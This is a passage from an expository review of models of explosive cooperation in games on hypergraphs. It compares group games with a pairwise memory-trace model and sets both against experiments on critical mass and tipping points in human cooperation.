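The position of the tricritical point does not depend on selection strength. At S = 0 the payoff difference shrinks in proportion to ρ, so replacing the hyperbolic tangent with its argument changes only terms of order ρ⁴ and higher. The approximation therefore gives this position exactly for a well-mixed population.

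### The phase diagram

Villegas and Meloni use S as the control parameter because its sign determines whether isolated cooperators spread. The table shows what happens in a large well-mixed population as S rises, again for T = 1.1 and a = 1.

| δ | Cooperative state first appears at | Its level there | Its level just above S = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | S = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/11 | S = 0 | 0 | 0 |
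| 0.2 | S = −0.025 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 1/3 | S = −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | S = −0.26 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

In the last three rows, the cooperative state appears at a saddle-node point and coexists with full defection until S reaches zero. The explosive transition that Civilini and colleagues reported, at S = −0.1 and δ = 1/3, is one point on a line of such saddle-node points.

At the tricritical point (δ = 1/11), cooperation still starts from zero but rises much more steeply. At S = 0.001, about 9% of the population cooperates, compared with about 1% when individuals play only in pairs. Cooperation grows as the square root of S rather than in proportion to it, so dividing S by 100 reduces cooperation only to about a tenth.

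The three-term equation locates the tricritical point exactly, but it is inaccurate at the explosive transition, where half the population cooperates. At S = −0.1, it gives a threshold of δ = 0.49 instead of 0.33, and a new state with 29% cooperators instead of 50%. A model must therefore match more than g₁, g₂ and g₃ to reproduce the explosive transition in detail. The table uses the full payoff difference, as Villegas and Meloni do for their phase diagram.

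### The same diagram in older models

This phase diagram is much older than games on hypergraphs. In *Tricritical directed percolation*, Lübeck (2005) analysed the same equation for particles on a grid. Single particles disappear or produce a neighbour, and two adjacent particles can also produce a third. When this pair reaction is frequent enough, the transition changes from continuous to discontinuous. The approximate equations give the same line of continuous transitions, tricritical point and region with two stable states.

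Lübeck's model shows that a jump doesn't require a hypergraph, because it runs on an ordinary grid. But the additional reaction still involves three sites, two with particles and one empty. Contagion models in which a person needs two infected neighbours at once to become infected also produce a jump without a hypergraph, and each of those infections involves three people.

Memory can produce a critical mass even when people meet only in pairs and the second exposure comes long after the first. In the model from *Universal behavior in a generalized model of contagion* (Dodds and Watts, 2004), each person meets one randomly chosen other person per time step. If the other is infected, the person may receive a dose, and anyone whose doses over the last few steps exceed a threshold becomes infected. A critical mass appears if two doses are more than twice as likely to cause infection as one.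 In an example with a memory of ten steps, an outbreak that began with 17.4% of people infected died out, while one that began with 17.5% grew until 90% were infected.

### Traces of earlier meetings

Villegas and Meloni built a counterpart for games. Their population contains cooperators, defectors and three kinds of short-lived trace, called X, Y and Z. Each event involves at most two participants, counting traces as participants.

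| Who meets | What can happen |
|---|---|
| A cooperator and a defector | One copies the other, or they leave a Z |
| Two cooperators | They leave an X |
| A defector and an X | The defector switches to cooperation, or a Y appears |
| A cooperator and a Y | The cooperator switches to defection |
| A cooperator and a Z | The cooperator switches to defection |

An X is thus a sign that two players recently cooperated with each other, and it draws defectors towards cooperation. Y and Z draw cooperators towards defection. All traces fade at the same rate, and influencing a player doesn't use them up.

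Villegas and Meloni call this memory, but no particular player carries a trace, and anyone in the population can come across it. The model is therefore closer to a population in which news of recent meetings circulates than to one in which players remember their own past.

The copying rates depend only on S. When S = −0.1 and a defector meets a cooperator, the defector copies the cooperator at a rate of 0.475, and the cooperator copies the defector at a rate of 0.525. These rates alone would lead to full defection.

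### How pairs produce ρ²

In a three-player game, a defector with two cooperating partners is affected by both at once. In a well-mixed population, the probability that a random player is in this situation is ρ²(1 − ρ). The memory model has to produce the same factor using only two-player interactions.

Let x be the number of X traces per player, and let ν be the rate at which traces fade. Two random players both cooperate with probability ρ², so new X traces appear at a rate of νρ² per player. Existing ones disappear at a rate of νx. The number settles where these rates are equal, at

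x = ρ².

With 60% cooperators, for example, there are 36 X traces for every 100 players. Defectors make up a fraction 1 − ρ of the population, so they meet X traces at a rate proportional to x(1 − ρ), which is ρ²(1 − ρ). Each defector meets only the X that two cooperators left when they met earlier.

The other traces work the same way. Cooperators and defectors meet at a rate proportional to ρ(1 − ρ), so z settles at ρ(1 − ρ). Y traces come from meetings between defectors and X traces, so y settles at ρ²(1 − ρ). If k_X, k_Y and k_Z are the rates at which the traces change players' strategies, the cooperation level obeys

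dρ/dt = ρ(1 − ρ)[g₁ + (k_X − k_Z)ρ − k_Yρ²].

The expression in brackets has the same form as the payoff difference in the three-player model, S + (cδ − b − 2S)ρ − cδρ². Villegas and Meloni therefore set k_X − k_Z to (cδ − b − 2S)/2 and k_Y to cδ/2. With these values, the equation also matches the ρ⁴ term, so it gives the right threshold as well as the right behaviour near full defection.

For T = 1.1, S = −0.1 and a = 1, k_X and k_Y are both 0.6δ, and Z isn't needed. The next table shows the average flow towards cooperation, in players per unit of time, for a population of 100,000 at δ = 0.4 once the traces have settled.

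| Cooperation level | From copying | From X | From Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −800 | +768 | −154 | −186 |
| 50% | −1,250 | +3,000 | −1,500 | +250 |
| 90% | −450 | +1,944 | −1,750 | −256 |

At 20% cooperators, X traces are too rare to offset the losses from copying. At 50%, the gains from X traces exceed those losses. At 90%, few defectors are left to recruit, while Y traces continue to turn cooperators into defectors. The net change in cooperators switches sign at 30% and 70%, which are the critical mass and the stable level in the three-player model.

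The two models agree on these levels by construction, because Villegas and Meloni calculated the rates from the payoffs of the group game. The memory model has no three-player games, so δ only labels a particular choice of rates. In the memory model's own parameters, the cooperative state appears when k_X and k_Y reach 0.2. The model shows that pair meetings with traces are sufficient for the jump, but it does not independently explain why the rates should have these values. It also generally needs three kinds of trace to replace one kind of group game, and *When higher-order interactions matter* (2026) cautions that a model may have a pairwise version that is no simpler.

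### Tests in well-mixed populations

The equation describes averages, but in a finite population both strategies and traces fluctuate. Villegas and Meloni therefore simulated the memory model event by event and compared it with the group game.

They first set S to zero and varied the population N from 10 to 500,000 players. At a critical point, chance eventually eliminates the cooperators, and the quasistationary level of cooperation falls as the population grows. How fast it falls depends on the lowest power of ρ in the average change. On the line of continuous transitions, the lowest power is ρ², and the level is proportional to N^(−1/2). At the tricritical point, g₂ is also zero, so the lowest power is ρ³, and the level is proportional to N^(−1/3).

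| Effect of a population 100 times larger | Continuous line | Tricritical point |
|---|---|---|
| Quasistationary cooperation level | falls to 1/10 | falls to about 1/4.6 |
| Time until one strategy dies out | 10 times longer | about 22 times longer |

Simulations of the memory model followed both laws. They also matched the levels and times that Villegas and Meloni calculated exactly for the group game in a well-mixed population. Many unrelated well-mixed models share the same powers of N, so agreement on those alone would be weak evidence. Matching the levels with no adjustable parameters left is stronger evidence, and it shows that the fluctuating traces don't disturb the equation much.

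To study the explosive transition, they simulated the memory model at S = −0.1 in a well-mixed population of 20,000 players, the same number as in their hypergraph simulations of the group game. The stable cooperation level followed the same curve in both sets of simulations, with about 70% cooperators at δ = 0.4.

The critical mass was also about the same in both models. At δ = 0.5, the chance of reaching the cooperative state rose from 0 to 1 near a starting level of 21% cooperators, for populations of 500 to 50,000 players. After Villegas and Meloni rescaled the results for population size, the curves for the two models coincided.

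This comparison is more informative because models in the same universality class usually have different critical masses. The agreement therefore comes from the rates that Villegas and Meloni chose, not from universality, and it confirms that these rates work in simulations as the equation predicts.

The fluctuations of the two models differ slightly. In the cooperative state at δ = 0.4, players in the memory model change strategy about 29% more often than those in the group game, because traces cause switches in addition to those caused by copying. At the critical mass for δ = 0.5, they switch only about 8% more often, too small a difference to visibly separate the success curves. Villegas and Meloni suggest that fine details of the fluctuations could help distinguish the two mechanisms.

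However, the group game ran on a hypergraph, while the memory model had no network, so any player could meet any trace. On an ordinary network where players have few neighbours, traces would probably affect mostly the players near those who left them. It is an open question whether the jump would still occur there.

### Tests on a triangular lattice

Several universality classes have the same exponents in well-mixed populations, so telling them apart requires a system with fewer than four dimensions. Villegas and Meloni used a triangular lattice, where each player has six neighbours and belongs to six small triangles. In one version, neighbours play a two-player game along each link. In the other, all games are between the three players of a small triangle.

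Both should belong to the directed percolation class if the conjecture of Janssen and Grassberger is right. *Recent advances in percolation theory and its applications* (2015) lists its conditions, one of which is that the system has only one state it cannot leave. Games under pure imitation have two, full defection and full cooperation. But full cooperation is unstable when T is above 1, so Villegas and Meloni expected the conjecture to apply. The conjecture has no rigorous proof, though numerical evidence strongly supports it.

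They started with a single cooperator among defectors and followed its descendants, meaning the players who adopted its strategy directly or through others. The lattices had up to 4,096 × 4,096 players, and no cluster of cooperators reached the edge before a run ended. They did about 460 million runs for the two-player game and 46 million for the three-player game. They also measured how fast cooperation declined in separate runs that began with half the players cooperating. At the critical point, each quantity follows a power of time.

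| Power of time | Two-player game | Three-player game | Directed percolation, two dimensions | Well mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that cooperators survive | −0.44 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −1 |
| Average number of cooperators | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Mean squared radius of surviving clusters | 1.135 | 1.134 | 1.133 | 1 |
| Cooperation level, starting from one half | −0.45 | −0.44 | −0.45 | −1 |

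The uncertainties are between 0.002 and 0.03. For comparison, *Universal scaling behavior of non-equilibrium phase transitions* gives a survival exponent of −0.16 for directed percolation in one dimension and −0.73 in three, so the results clearly belong to the two-dimensional class. The two-player result agrees with what Szabó and colleagues found for the extinction of cooperators on other lattices. The new finding is that a game without any pair interactions has the same exponents.

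Their thresholds are far apart, at S = 0.0375 in the two-player game and S = 0.262 in the three-player game. The position of a lone cooperator at the threshold also differs:

- In the two-player game, it earns 6 × 0.0375 = 0.23 in total, while each neighbouring defector earns 1.1. It is at a clear disadvantage until a neighbour joins it, but two adjacent cooperators earn 1 from each other.
- In the three-player game, it earns 6 × 0.262 = 1.57, while each neighbour earns 1.0 from the two triangles they share. It does better than its neighbours at first, but two cooperators in a triangle with a defector earn only 0.25 each.

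Cooperation thus starts in quite different ways in the two games, but near the threshold it spreads and dies out by the same laws.

### What the lattice results leave open

The lattice simulations cover only continuous transitions. In the three-player game, G (0.25) is below W (0.5), which makes g₂ negative at S = 0. The well-mixed equation would place the game at the tricritical point if G equalled W, and would predict a jump only if G exceeded W. Both thresholds also lie at positive S, where a player does better by cooperating when everyone else defects, so neither transition takes place in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

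The lattice results therefore provide no direct evidence about explosive transitions. They don't test the memory model either, because Villegas and Meloni simulated only the two games there. Their construction would also need changes to apply to this three-player game. It requires c to be zero or positive because k_Y can't be negative, but c is negative here because G is so far below W.

It is hard to predict whether a jump would occur on a lattice with G above W. Lübeck's particle model had discontinuous transitions in two dimensions, with a small but visible hysteresis. Civilini and colleagues saw no bistability on the lattices they tried. In the contagion model of Meloni and colleagues, weak random differences in local infection rates smoothed out the jump on networks that behave as if they had fewer than two dimensions. Similar differences between players might also smooth out the jump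 in games.

### Memory that fades

The memory model has the same resting points however quickly its traces fade, because traces that fade faster are also created faster. But it follows the same path to those points as the group game only when traces adjust much faster than the cooperation level. In the main simulations, traces lasted 0.1 units of time on average, during which a player makes about 0.1 attempts to copy someone. Simulations with traces that faded three and ten times faster gave the same results.

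With slower traces, the current cooperation level is no longer enough to predict what happens next, because the traces still reflect earlier levels. Pérez-Reche shows more generally that removing a variable from a model normally leaves a memory of the past in the equations, and that this memory reduces to an immediate group effect only if the removed variable is fast. In the memory model, very slow Y or Z traces can even make the cooperative state unstable.

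Traces that never faded would change the problem more fundamentally. Villegas and Meloni compare them to permanent immunity in an epidemic, which leaves a lasting record of where the disease has been and puts the epidemic in a different universality class, dynamic percolation. For the same reason, they expect group games to produce new large-scale behaviour only if the games add something that survives coarse-graining, such as another slowly changing quantity, a conservation law or a new symmetry. The three-player games they analyse add none of these.

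## What counts as a fair comparison with pairs

Villegas and Meloni's memory model produces the jump in cooperation without group games. Whether this weakens the case for group interactions depends on what a pairwise model may contain and what it has to reproduce. Four papers from September 2026 address this question for complex systems in general.

Pérez-Reche argues that an abrupt onset of cooperation does not show that interactions occur in groups. Villegas and Meloni ask which effects of group interactions remain at large scales, and so far see nothing new there. In *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models*, Rommens, Traversa and colleagues (2026) argue that a pairwise description can shift where a group effect appears but cannot remove it. Arenas, Battiston and Gabrielli defend group descriptions in *When higher-order interactions matter*. Battiston also co-wrote the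 2024 paper on explosive cooperation, but he, Arenas and Gabrielli accept that an abrupt transition alone is not evidence of group interactions.

They disagree mainly about what a successful pairwise model proves. For cooperation, the answer depends on whether the comparison removes the groups, replaces them with pairs, or allows any two-player model.

### Removing the groups

With T = 1.1 and S = −0.1, cooperators die out when all games are in pairs, but about 70% of players can cooperate when 40% of their games have three players.

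However, removing the three-player games takes away both the groups of three and the payoffs that reward cooperating when exactly one partner cooperates. In a strict dilemma, the jump disappears even if all the groups remain. The comparison therefore shows that these particular group games cause the jump in this model, but not that group size does.

### Replacing each group with its pairs

A stricter comparison keeps the same contacts but replaces each three-player game with three pair games. Each player takes part in two of the three, so a player with 12 pair games and 8 group games ends up with 28 pair games. If half the population cooperates, a cooperator in the original model earns 0.4 more in total than a defector. After the replacement, the cooperator earns 2.8 less than the defector, and cooperation dies out in a well-mixed population.

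Fitting the payoffs of the new pair games to the group game may not reproduce its behaviour. Suppose every group game has three players, and the gains from cooperating with zero, one and two cooperating partners are −0.1, 0.5 and −0.1. Pair games can produce only evenly spaced gains, and the closest such set by least squares is 0.1 in all three cases. Everybody would then end up cooperating from any mixed start, whereas the group game needs a critical mass of 9% cooperators and settles at 91%. No other pair payoffs would reproduce this in a well-mixed population, because the gain from cooperating in pair games follows a straight line as the share of cooperators rises, and a straight line cannot cross zero twice.

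It is possible to say exactly what the pairs leave out. Let x and y stand for the two partners' strategies, with 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The gain from cooperating in a group is

S + (a/2 − S)(x + y) − cxy,

or −0.1 + 0.6(x + y) − 1.2xy with these payoffs. The last term depends on both partners jointly, and its coefficient c also sets the height of the hump that causes the jump. Rommens and colleagues prove that joint terms like this are the same in every exact description of a rule that uses the same variables. Drawing the players as an ordinary network cannot get rid of them.

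By this standard, even the two-player game on an ordinary network is not strictly pairwise. Whether Ada copies Ben depends on Ben's payoff, which depends on what his partner Cleo does, so three players jointly affect Ada's next strategy. The memory model is more strictly pairwise than this usual baseline because its players copy each other at fixed rates.

Replacing groups with pairs also discards information about who plays together. Rommens and colleagues give a four-node example that can be turned into a game. Suppose Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan can move a boulder only if everyone in a group pushes. They could form one group of four or four overlapping groups of three, and a list of pairs cannot distinguish these arrangements because both contain the same six pairs. But if Ben and Cleo push and Dan doesn't, Ada's effort is wasted in the group of four, while it moves the boulder in her group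 of three with Ben and Cleo.

A list of pairs isn't necessarily simpler than a list of groups, either. Naming a group of three takes three names, but naming its pairs takes six. For separate groups of k players in a large population, Rommens and colleagues show that the pair list needs about k − 1 times as many bits as the group list. The extra length matters only if cooperation depends on the grouping. If it doesn't, a pair model can safely leave the grouping out.

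### Allowing any two-player model

The jump is easy to reproduce if a pair rule may depend on anything. Suppose all games are in pairs, but the payoffs vary with the cooperation level so that cooperating always gains

−0.1 + 0.48ρ(1 − ρ).

A cooperator then earns about 0.06 less than a defector when 10% or 90% cooperate, and 0.02 more when half do. A well-mixed population behaves exactly as it does with 40% three-player games, with the same critical mass. But the game between Ada and Ben now depends on what everyone else is doing.

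*When higher-order interactions matter* warns about this kind of reduction, in which information removed from the network reappears in the rule. In its main example, people pick one of their groups and may adopt the opposite opinion, with a chance that depends on how many members hold it. The paper proves that copying between pairs can reproduce this process exactly if each pair has a suitable weight. If the chance of switching is proportional to the share of members with the opposite opinion, the weights are constant and the pair model is simpler. Otherwise, the weights generally change with the opinions in each group, so the pair model still requires information about the groups. The pair game with varying payoffs is a weak explanation of cooperation for the same reason.

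Villegas and Meloni similarly require the two models to use comparable resources. A pair model that needs a far larger set of hidden variables shows only that another description exists. Their own memory model meets this condition fairly well, with about 49 X traces and 15 Y traces per 100 players when 70% of players cooperate.

### What has to match

Pérez-Reche turns these choices into a general criterion. A group model M* is reducible to a class of simpler models if the class contains some model M with

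d(Φ(M), Φ(M*)) ≤ ε.

Here Φ is the property to reproduce, d measures the mismatch, and ε is the largest acceptable mismatch. A claim that cooperation does or does not need groups is incomplete unless it specifies Φ, d, ε and the class of models. The table applies this criterion to the explosive transition.

| What has to match | Fixed two-player games, well mixed | Pair meetings with traces |
|---|---|---|
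| Two stable outcomes of any kind | yes, in the Stag Hunt | yes |
| Full defection and a stable mixture | no | yes |
| The threshold and the critical mass | no | yes, with rates taken from the group game |
| How often players change strategy | no | only roughly |
| Who affects whom in each event | no | no |

The result in the fourth row depends on the tolerance. At 10%, the memory model would pass at the critical mass for δ = 0.5, where players change strategy only slightly more often than in the group game, but it would fail in the cooperative state at δ = 0.4, where the difference is larger.

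Pérez-Reche calls the jump "non-diagnostic", meaning that a lower-order model can reproduce it without capturing the mechanism. The review explains that sudden onsets with two stable states are common in nonlinear systems whose parts reinforce each other, and the memory model is a specific example. But because an abrupt onset is easy to reproduce, doing so with pairs proves little about how a given population works. It shows that the jump can occur without group games, but the players may still be playing them.

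This distinction between a rule and its results goes back to *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2022). A group mechanism is part of the process that generates the data, while group behaviour is a pattern in the data that the parts cannot explain separately. Their example is three magnetic spins, each of which tends to point opposite to the other two. Three players in a triangle of Snowdrift games face the same problem, since each does best by doing the opposite of each partner, but the three cannot all differ from one another.

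Suppose three players never all choose the same strategy and the other six outcomes are equally likely. The total dependence among the players is 0.415 bits, but the dependence within the three pairs adds up to only 0.245 bits. A purely pairwise mechanism has produced group behaviour. The jump in cooperation is also behaviour, while the payoffs G and W are part of the mechanism.

Villegas and Meloni target the laws that remain after coarse-graining. "Arity is not a universality label", they write, where arity is the number of players that a rule couples. They accept that predicting a particular system is a different task, for which details can be indispensable. Knowing whether 10% cooperators are enough to start lasting cooperation requires the critical mass, which universality does not provide. Universality classes describe continuous transitions, so they also give little information about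 the size of a jump.

### A general route to explosive transitions

Kuehn and Bick (2020), in *A Universal Route to Explosive Phenomena*, explain why so many models acquire a jump when someone adds a new ingredient. Near a state that always exists, such as full defection, the dynamics typically reduce to

dρ/dt = g₁ρ + g₂ρ².

These are the first two terms of the coarse-grained equation for cooperation. The transition is continuous if g₂ is negative and explosive if g₂ is positive. A second parameter will usually affect g₂, so varying that parameter far enough can change one kind of transition into the other.

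In the game with three-player groups, that second parameter can be either δ or the temptation T. With a = 1 and δ fixed at 0.2, the transition at S = 0 changes from continuous to explosive as T falls below 1.25. Without groups, the same change occurs as T falls below 1. In that case, raising S through zero turns a Stag Hunt into a Harmony game, and a population made up almost entirely of defectors jumps to full cooperation.

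Kuehn and Bick write that a generic variation of this kind "must" change the type of transition. This is too strong for cooperation, where parameters have limits. When T is 1.1 and G is below W, g₂ at S = 0 stays negative for every possible δ, so adding group games never produces the jump.

### The parallel with social contagion

The same dispute exists over the spread of behaviour by contagion. In the model of Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2018), in *Simplicial models of social contagion*, a person can catch a behaviour from one contact, or from two members of a triangle who already have it. With the recovery rate set to 1, the fraction ρ of people with the behaviour follows

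dρ/dt = −ρ + λρ(1 − ρ) + λ_△ρ²(1 − ρ),

where λ measures infection through pairs and λ_△ infection through triangles. The quantity λ − 1 has the same role as S in the cooperation model, since its sign determines whether a few cases can spread.

If λ_△ is 2.5, a state with 37% infected appears suddenly at λ = 0.66, but only a large enough outbreak can reach it until λ passes 1. Without the triangle term, the transition is continuous at λ = 1. Replacing triangles with ordinary pair infections only increases λ, so the transition stays continuous. The jump returns if people on an ordinary network respond more than proportionally to several infected neighbours. These comparisons therefore give answers in the same order as for cooperation. Pérez-Reche still counts the last model as having a group mechanism, because the neighbours act jointly even though the network has only pairs.

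Other contagion models have jumps even though every infection passes between two people. In an example from Kuehn and Bick, healthy people drop infected contacts and connect to healthy people. When people have 20 contacts on average, the transition becomes explosive if the rewiring rate exceeds 21/19 times the recovery rate. A comparable change in a cooperation model would be to let players drop defectors, and that too would alter more than the number of players per game.

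A fair comparison also has to control for how people are distributed across groups. In *Disentangling the Role of Heterogeneity and Hyperedge Overlap in Explosive Contagion*, Malizia, Guzmán and colleagues (2025) studied infections that give permanent immunity, in populations with pairs and groups of three. In one comparison, people had about 12 pair contacts and 9 groups on average, with no overlap between pairs and groups. Making group membership more unequal while keeping these averages the same made the onset more abrupt. Researchers who add groups and hubs to a cooperation model at the same time could therefore mistake an effect of the hubs for an effect of the groups.

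Overlap lowered the threshold for an outbreak. Without overlap, group infections started only after pair infections had built up, while with full overlap both started together. Malizia and colleagues found explosive outbreaks at every level of overlap in their simulations with strong hubs. But Rao and Huang's cooperation game no longer had two clear outcomes on closed triangles, even though hubs were present. The effect of overlap therefore needs to be tested in games, not just in contagion.

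### Telling groups from pairs with memory

Final cooperation levels cannot distinguish the group game from the memory model. Rommens and colleagues propose a test that might, which keeps the number of active neighbours fixed while changing which groups they belong to. Suppose Ada plays two three-player games and two of her four partners cooperate. She gains 1.0 in total by cooperating if each group has one cooperating partner, but loses 0.2 if both are in the same group. In four pair games, she would lose 0.4 either way.

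If Ada's behaviour changes after the regrouping, it depends on more than the number of cooperators around her. No change would be weaker evidence, since some group games also depend only on that number. Regrouping alone might not rule out memory, because Ben and Cleo now meet in the same group, and their meeting could influence Ada if traces mainly affect people nearby.

Villegas and Meloni therefore suggest interventions that separate the effect of simultaneous exposure from that of accumulated memory. For example, Ada could meet Ben and Cleo either together or one after the other, with the same total number of meetings. Even a short gap should remove an effect that requires both to be present, while an effect that comes from fading memory traces should weaken gradually as the gap grows. If traces last 0.1 time units on average, 37% would remain after a gap of 0.1 and 5% after a gap of 0.3.

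Traces could also be made to fade faster without changing how often players leave them, perhaps by deleting records of past meetings sooner. In the memory model at δ = 0.4, doubling the speed of fading would raise the critical mass from 30% to 59%, and populations above it would reach full cooperation instead of 70%. At four times the speed, cooperators would always die out. The group game has no traces, so its critical mass would stay at 30%.

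Such tests require records with precise times. If Ada trades with Ben in the morning and with Cleo in the afternoon, a daily record may list all three as a group. Pérez-Reche calls this temporal aggregation, and it can make pair meetings look like group interactions before anyone fits a model of cooperation to the data.

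## What experiments with people show

Civilini and colleagues compare the critical mass in their model, 30% cooperators at δ = 0.4, with the number of people needed to start social change in experiments. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues ran one such experiment, but their players met only in pairs and faced no social dilemma.

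### A committed minority in a naming game

In one experiment, 194 people recruited online played in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a program paired the members of each group at random and showed everyone the same picture of a face. Both players in a pair typed a name for it. They each gained $0.10 if the names matched and lost $0.10 if not, and then saw what their partner had typed. Every group soon settled on one name.

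Confederates of the researchers then began typing a different name and kept using it until the end. In five groups, they made up at most 21% of the players, and on average only 6% of the others used the new name in the final round. In the other five groups, they made up 25% to 31%, and at least 72% of the others switched. In one pair of groups that differed by a single confederate, the new name spread only in the group with the extra one.

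When two players' choices don't match, both lose the same amount, so nobody can gain at a partner's expense. The game resembles a Stag Hunt in which the two ways of coordinating are equally good. The experiment is good evidence that populations can tip without group games, but because players have no temptation to defect, it doesn't show that a critical mass can overcome one.

The *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* describe a simple model in which each player uses the name they have met most often in their last 12 encounters. The model has a saddle-node point at about 24% confederates. With 21% confederates, a large population settles into a state where about 2% of the other players use the new name at any time. Above 24%, no such state exists, and everybody ends up switching.

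Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% threshold is not universal. In their model, fewer than 10% confederates are enough if the new name has twice the payoff of the old one. The threshold rises to about 40% if people remember their last 100 encounters.

### Why stubborn players need smaller numbers

The confederates never switched back, but the first cooperators in the hypergraph model can become defectors at any time. If everyone in the naming game could switch, the more common name would have the advantage, so the critical mass would be 50% rather than 25%.

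Stubborn players would make an even larger difference in the cooperation model. Suppose a fraction z of a large well-mixed population always cooperates, and everybody else imitates as before. With the selection strength of the main simulations, the cooperation level changes at the rate

(1 − ρ)[ρ tanh(Δ/2) + z/(1 + exp Δ)],

where Δ is a cooperator's average payoff advantage per game. The second term is the number of switches to defection that the stubborn cooperators fail to make. At δ = 0.4 and a = 1, z = 0.6% is enough to carry the population from almost full defection to the cooperative state. With selection 20 times stronger, it takes about 8%. The critical mass of 30% and the 25% in the naming game thus measure different things, and their similarity is a coincidence.

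### Another meaning of "critical mass"

Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019), in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, studied a social dilemma played in groups. In their game, "critical mass" means the number of contributors beyond which further contributions add nothing. For example, if a hospital needs 50 litres of blood, a fifty-first litre saves no more lives.

The researchers recruited 200 volunteers in Spain, 107 of whom made every decision. The volunteers played eight online sessions, two weeks apart, in groups that shrank from 40 people in the first session to 5 in the last. Each contribution cost the contributor 10 points. Only the first 10 contributions in one version of the game, and the first 20 in the other, gave every member of the group 5 points, including the contributor. A contributor therefore lost 5 points on balance, or 10 if the group had already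 reached that limit.

The well-mixed models predict no critical mass of initial cooperators in this game, because defecting always gives a higher payoff. The experiment couldn't have revealed one anyway, because players learned nothing about others' choices or their own payoffs until after the last session.

The number of useful contributions had no detectable effect on cooperation. Players cooperated somewhat more in larger groups, and the fitted model put the odds that a player cooperated about 1.8 times as high in groups of 40 as in groups of five. However, every volunteer played in the different group sizes in the same order, so a gradual decline in willingness to cooperate over the 14 weeks would have produced the same pattern.

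The results also disagree with an earlier experiment in *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II* (Capraro and Barcelo, 2015), where cooperation peaked in groups of 15. Pereda and colleagues suggest that this peak may have been an outlier. So the effect of group size alone is uncertain, even in games designed to measure it.

### High and low paths in Honduran villages

The experiment closest to the predicted bistability took place in 134 villages in Honduras. For *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025) had 2,591 villagers play ten rounds of a public goods game in fixed, anonymous groups of five. Players could contribute up to 12 lempiras per round, and a typical rural income is about 50 lempiras a day.

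Contributions soon separated into a high and a low path. Players seldom moved between them, and drops to the low path were more common than rises to the high one. The chance of finishing on the high path increased sharply once about 60% of players had contributed more than average in the first few rounds.

This pattern is consistent with a critical mass but doesn't establish one, because the researchers observed the early share of high contributors instead of assigning it. A group that happens to contain several people who contribute more than others in every round will start high and finish high without any tipping. Papamichalis and colleagues found that most of the remaining variation was between individuals and little was between villages. They addressed part of this problem by using the chance make-up of the groups to estimate how players affected each other. When the others' average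 contribution was higher in one round for reasons unrelated to the player, the player's contribution rose by about the same amount in the next.

The experiment also had no pair games and no mixing between groups. It suggests that separate groups can settle at different levels of cooperation, whereas the hypergraph model predicts that a whole connected population will settle at one of two levels.

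### Do people copy those who earn more?

Players in the models compare payoffs, but the Honduran results fit a different rule, in which people adjust to what others have contributed. When group members share a public good equally, those who contribute least earn most, so if everyone copied the highest earner in their group, contributions would fall in every group, including those on the high path. Papamichalis and colleagues calibrated a Fermi-type imitation process to their data, but such a fit doesn't show that players compared their earnings.

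Payoff comparisons can't explain the naming game either, because both players always earn the same from an encounter and neither sees anyone else's earnings. The rule based on the last 12 encounters correctly predicts about 80% of players' choices.

In *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation*, people played a Prisoner's Dilemma with one member of their group at a time. They cooperated in 57% of trials and repeated the partner's previous choice in 70%. People cooperated more but reciprocated less as their groups grew.

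Reciprocity could also explain a jump in an experiment. If people cooperate whenever most of the others they saw last time did, a majority reinforces itself, so the population has a critical mass whatever the payoffs are. Finding two stable outcomes in groups of three would therefore not be enough to confirm the model's explanation, which depends on G being above W.

Some people may not adjust at all. About half of the volunteers who finished the Spanish experiment always defected, and 8% to 9% always cooperated. They had little reason to change without feedback, so they may not be stubborn in general. But if half of a population always defected, 9% always cooperated and the rest imitated with the model's weak selection, cooperation would settle at about 15% at any δ. The rest would keep copying both stubborn groups, so neither full defection nor a highly cooperative state would last.

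### One strategy for every game?

The explosive transition in δ also depends on players using the same strategy in pairs and groups. Sadekar and colleagues dropped this assumption because behaviour can depend on group size.

If people choose and learn separately for each kind of game, cooperation can last only in group games. With the main payoffs and a = 1, cooperation in those games settles at 91% from any mixed start above 9%, whether group games are common or rare. This critical mass applies only within group games. Above it, overall cooperation is 0.91δ, which rises steadily from zero as group games become more common, with no threshold at one third.

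People treat the same game differently depending on what other games they are playing. In an experiment from *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, players could give up 2 points for a partner to receive 4. When this was their only game, they cooperated 78.6% of the time. When they also played a second game, in which giving up 2 points gave the partner only 3, cooperation in the first game fell to 60.5% with the same partner in both games and 62.4% with different partners. Both games were played in pairs, so adding group games to someone's pair games could change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to groups.

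These high rates also show that the models' baseline describes repeated games between people poorly. Players in this experiment met for at least 20 rounds, which gave them reasons to reciprocate. A player in the hypergraph model can't reward or punish a particular partner.

### Do people face payoffs with G above W?

Experimenters choose the payoffs in a laboratory game, so the results can show how people respond to those payoffs but not how common they are outside the laboratory. In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) compared both kinds of incentive in 16 treatments with more than 1,600 participants.

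In one experiment, two equal players played a linear game in which they got back 0.8 coins for each coin they contributed, so keeping a coin always paid more within a round. Players still contributed about 70% of their coins, and this changed little over 20 rounds. The researchers attribute this mostly to reciprocity.

In the threshold game, two equal players each had 24 coins, and each received another 20 if the pair together contributed at least half of their coins. If both gave 12, each ended with 32. If neither gave anything, each kept 24. If only one gave 12, that player ended with 12 and the other with 24. If players can only give 12 or nothing, the game is a Stag Hunt with a critical mass of 60%, again without groups of three.

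Researchers often use threshold games to model problems such as preventing a climate catastrophe, where efforts below a minimum achieve little. These games, like hunts that need a minimum number of hunters, make payoffs with G above W plausible. However, the players in the hypergraph model are otherwise alike, whereas real contributors differ. When Wang and colleagues gave one player 36 coins and the other 12, total payoffs in the threshold game fell, probably because players disagreed about how much each should contribute.

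### What a direct test would look like

No experiment appears to have varied the share of three-player games or assigned the starting level of cooperation in a population that plays both pair and group games. Existing methods would allow such a test.

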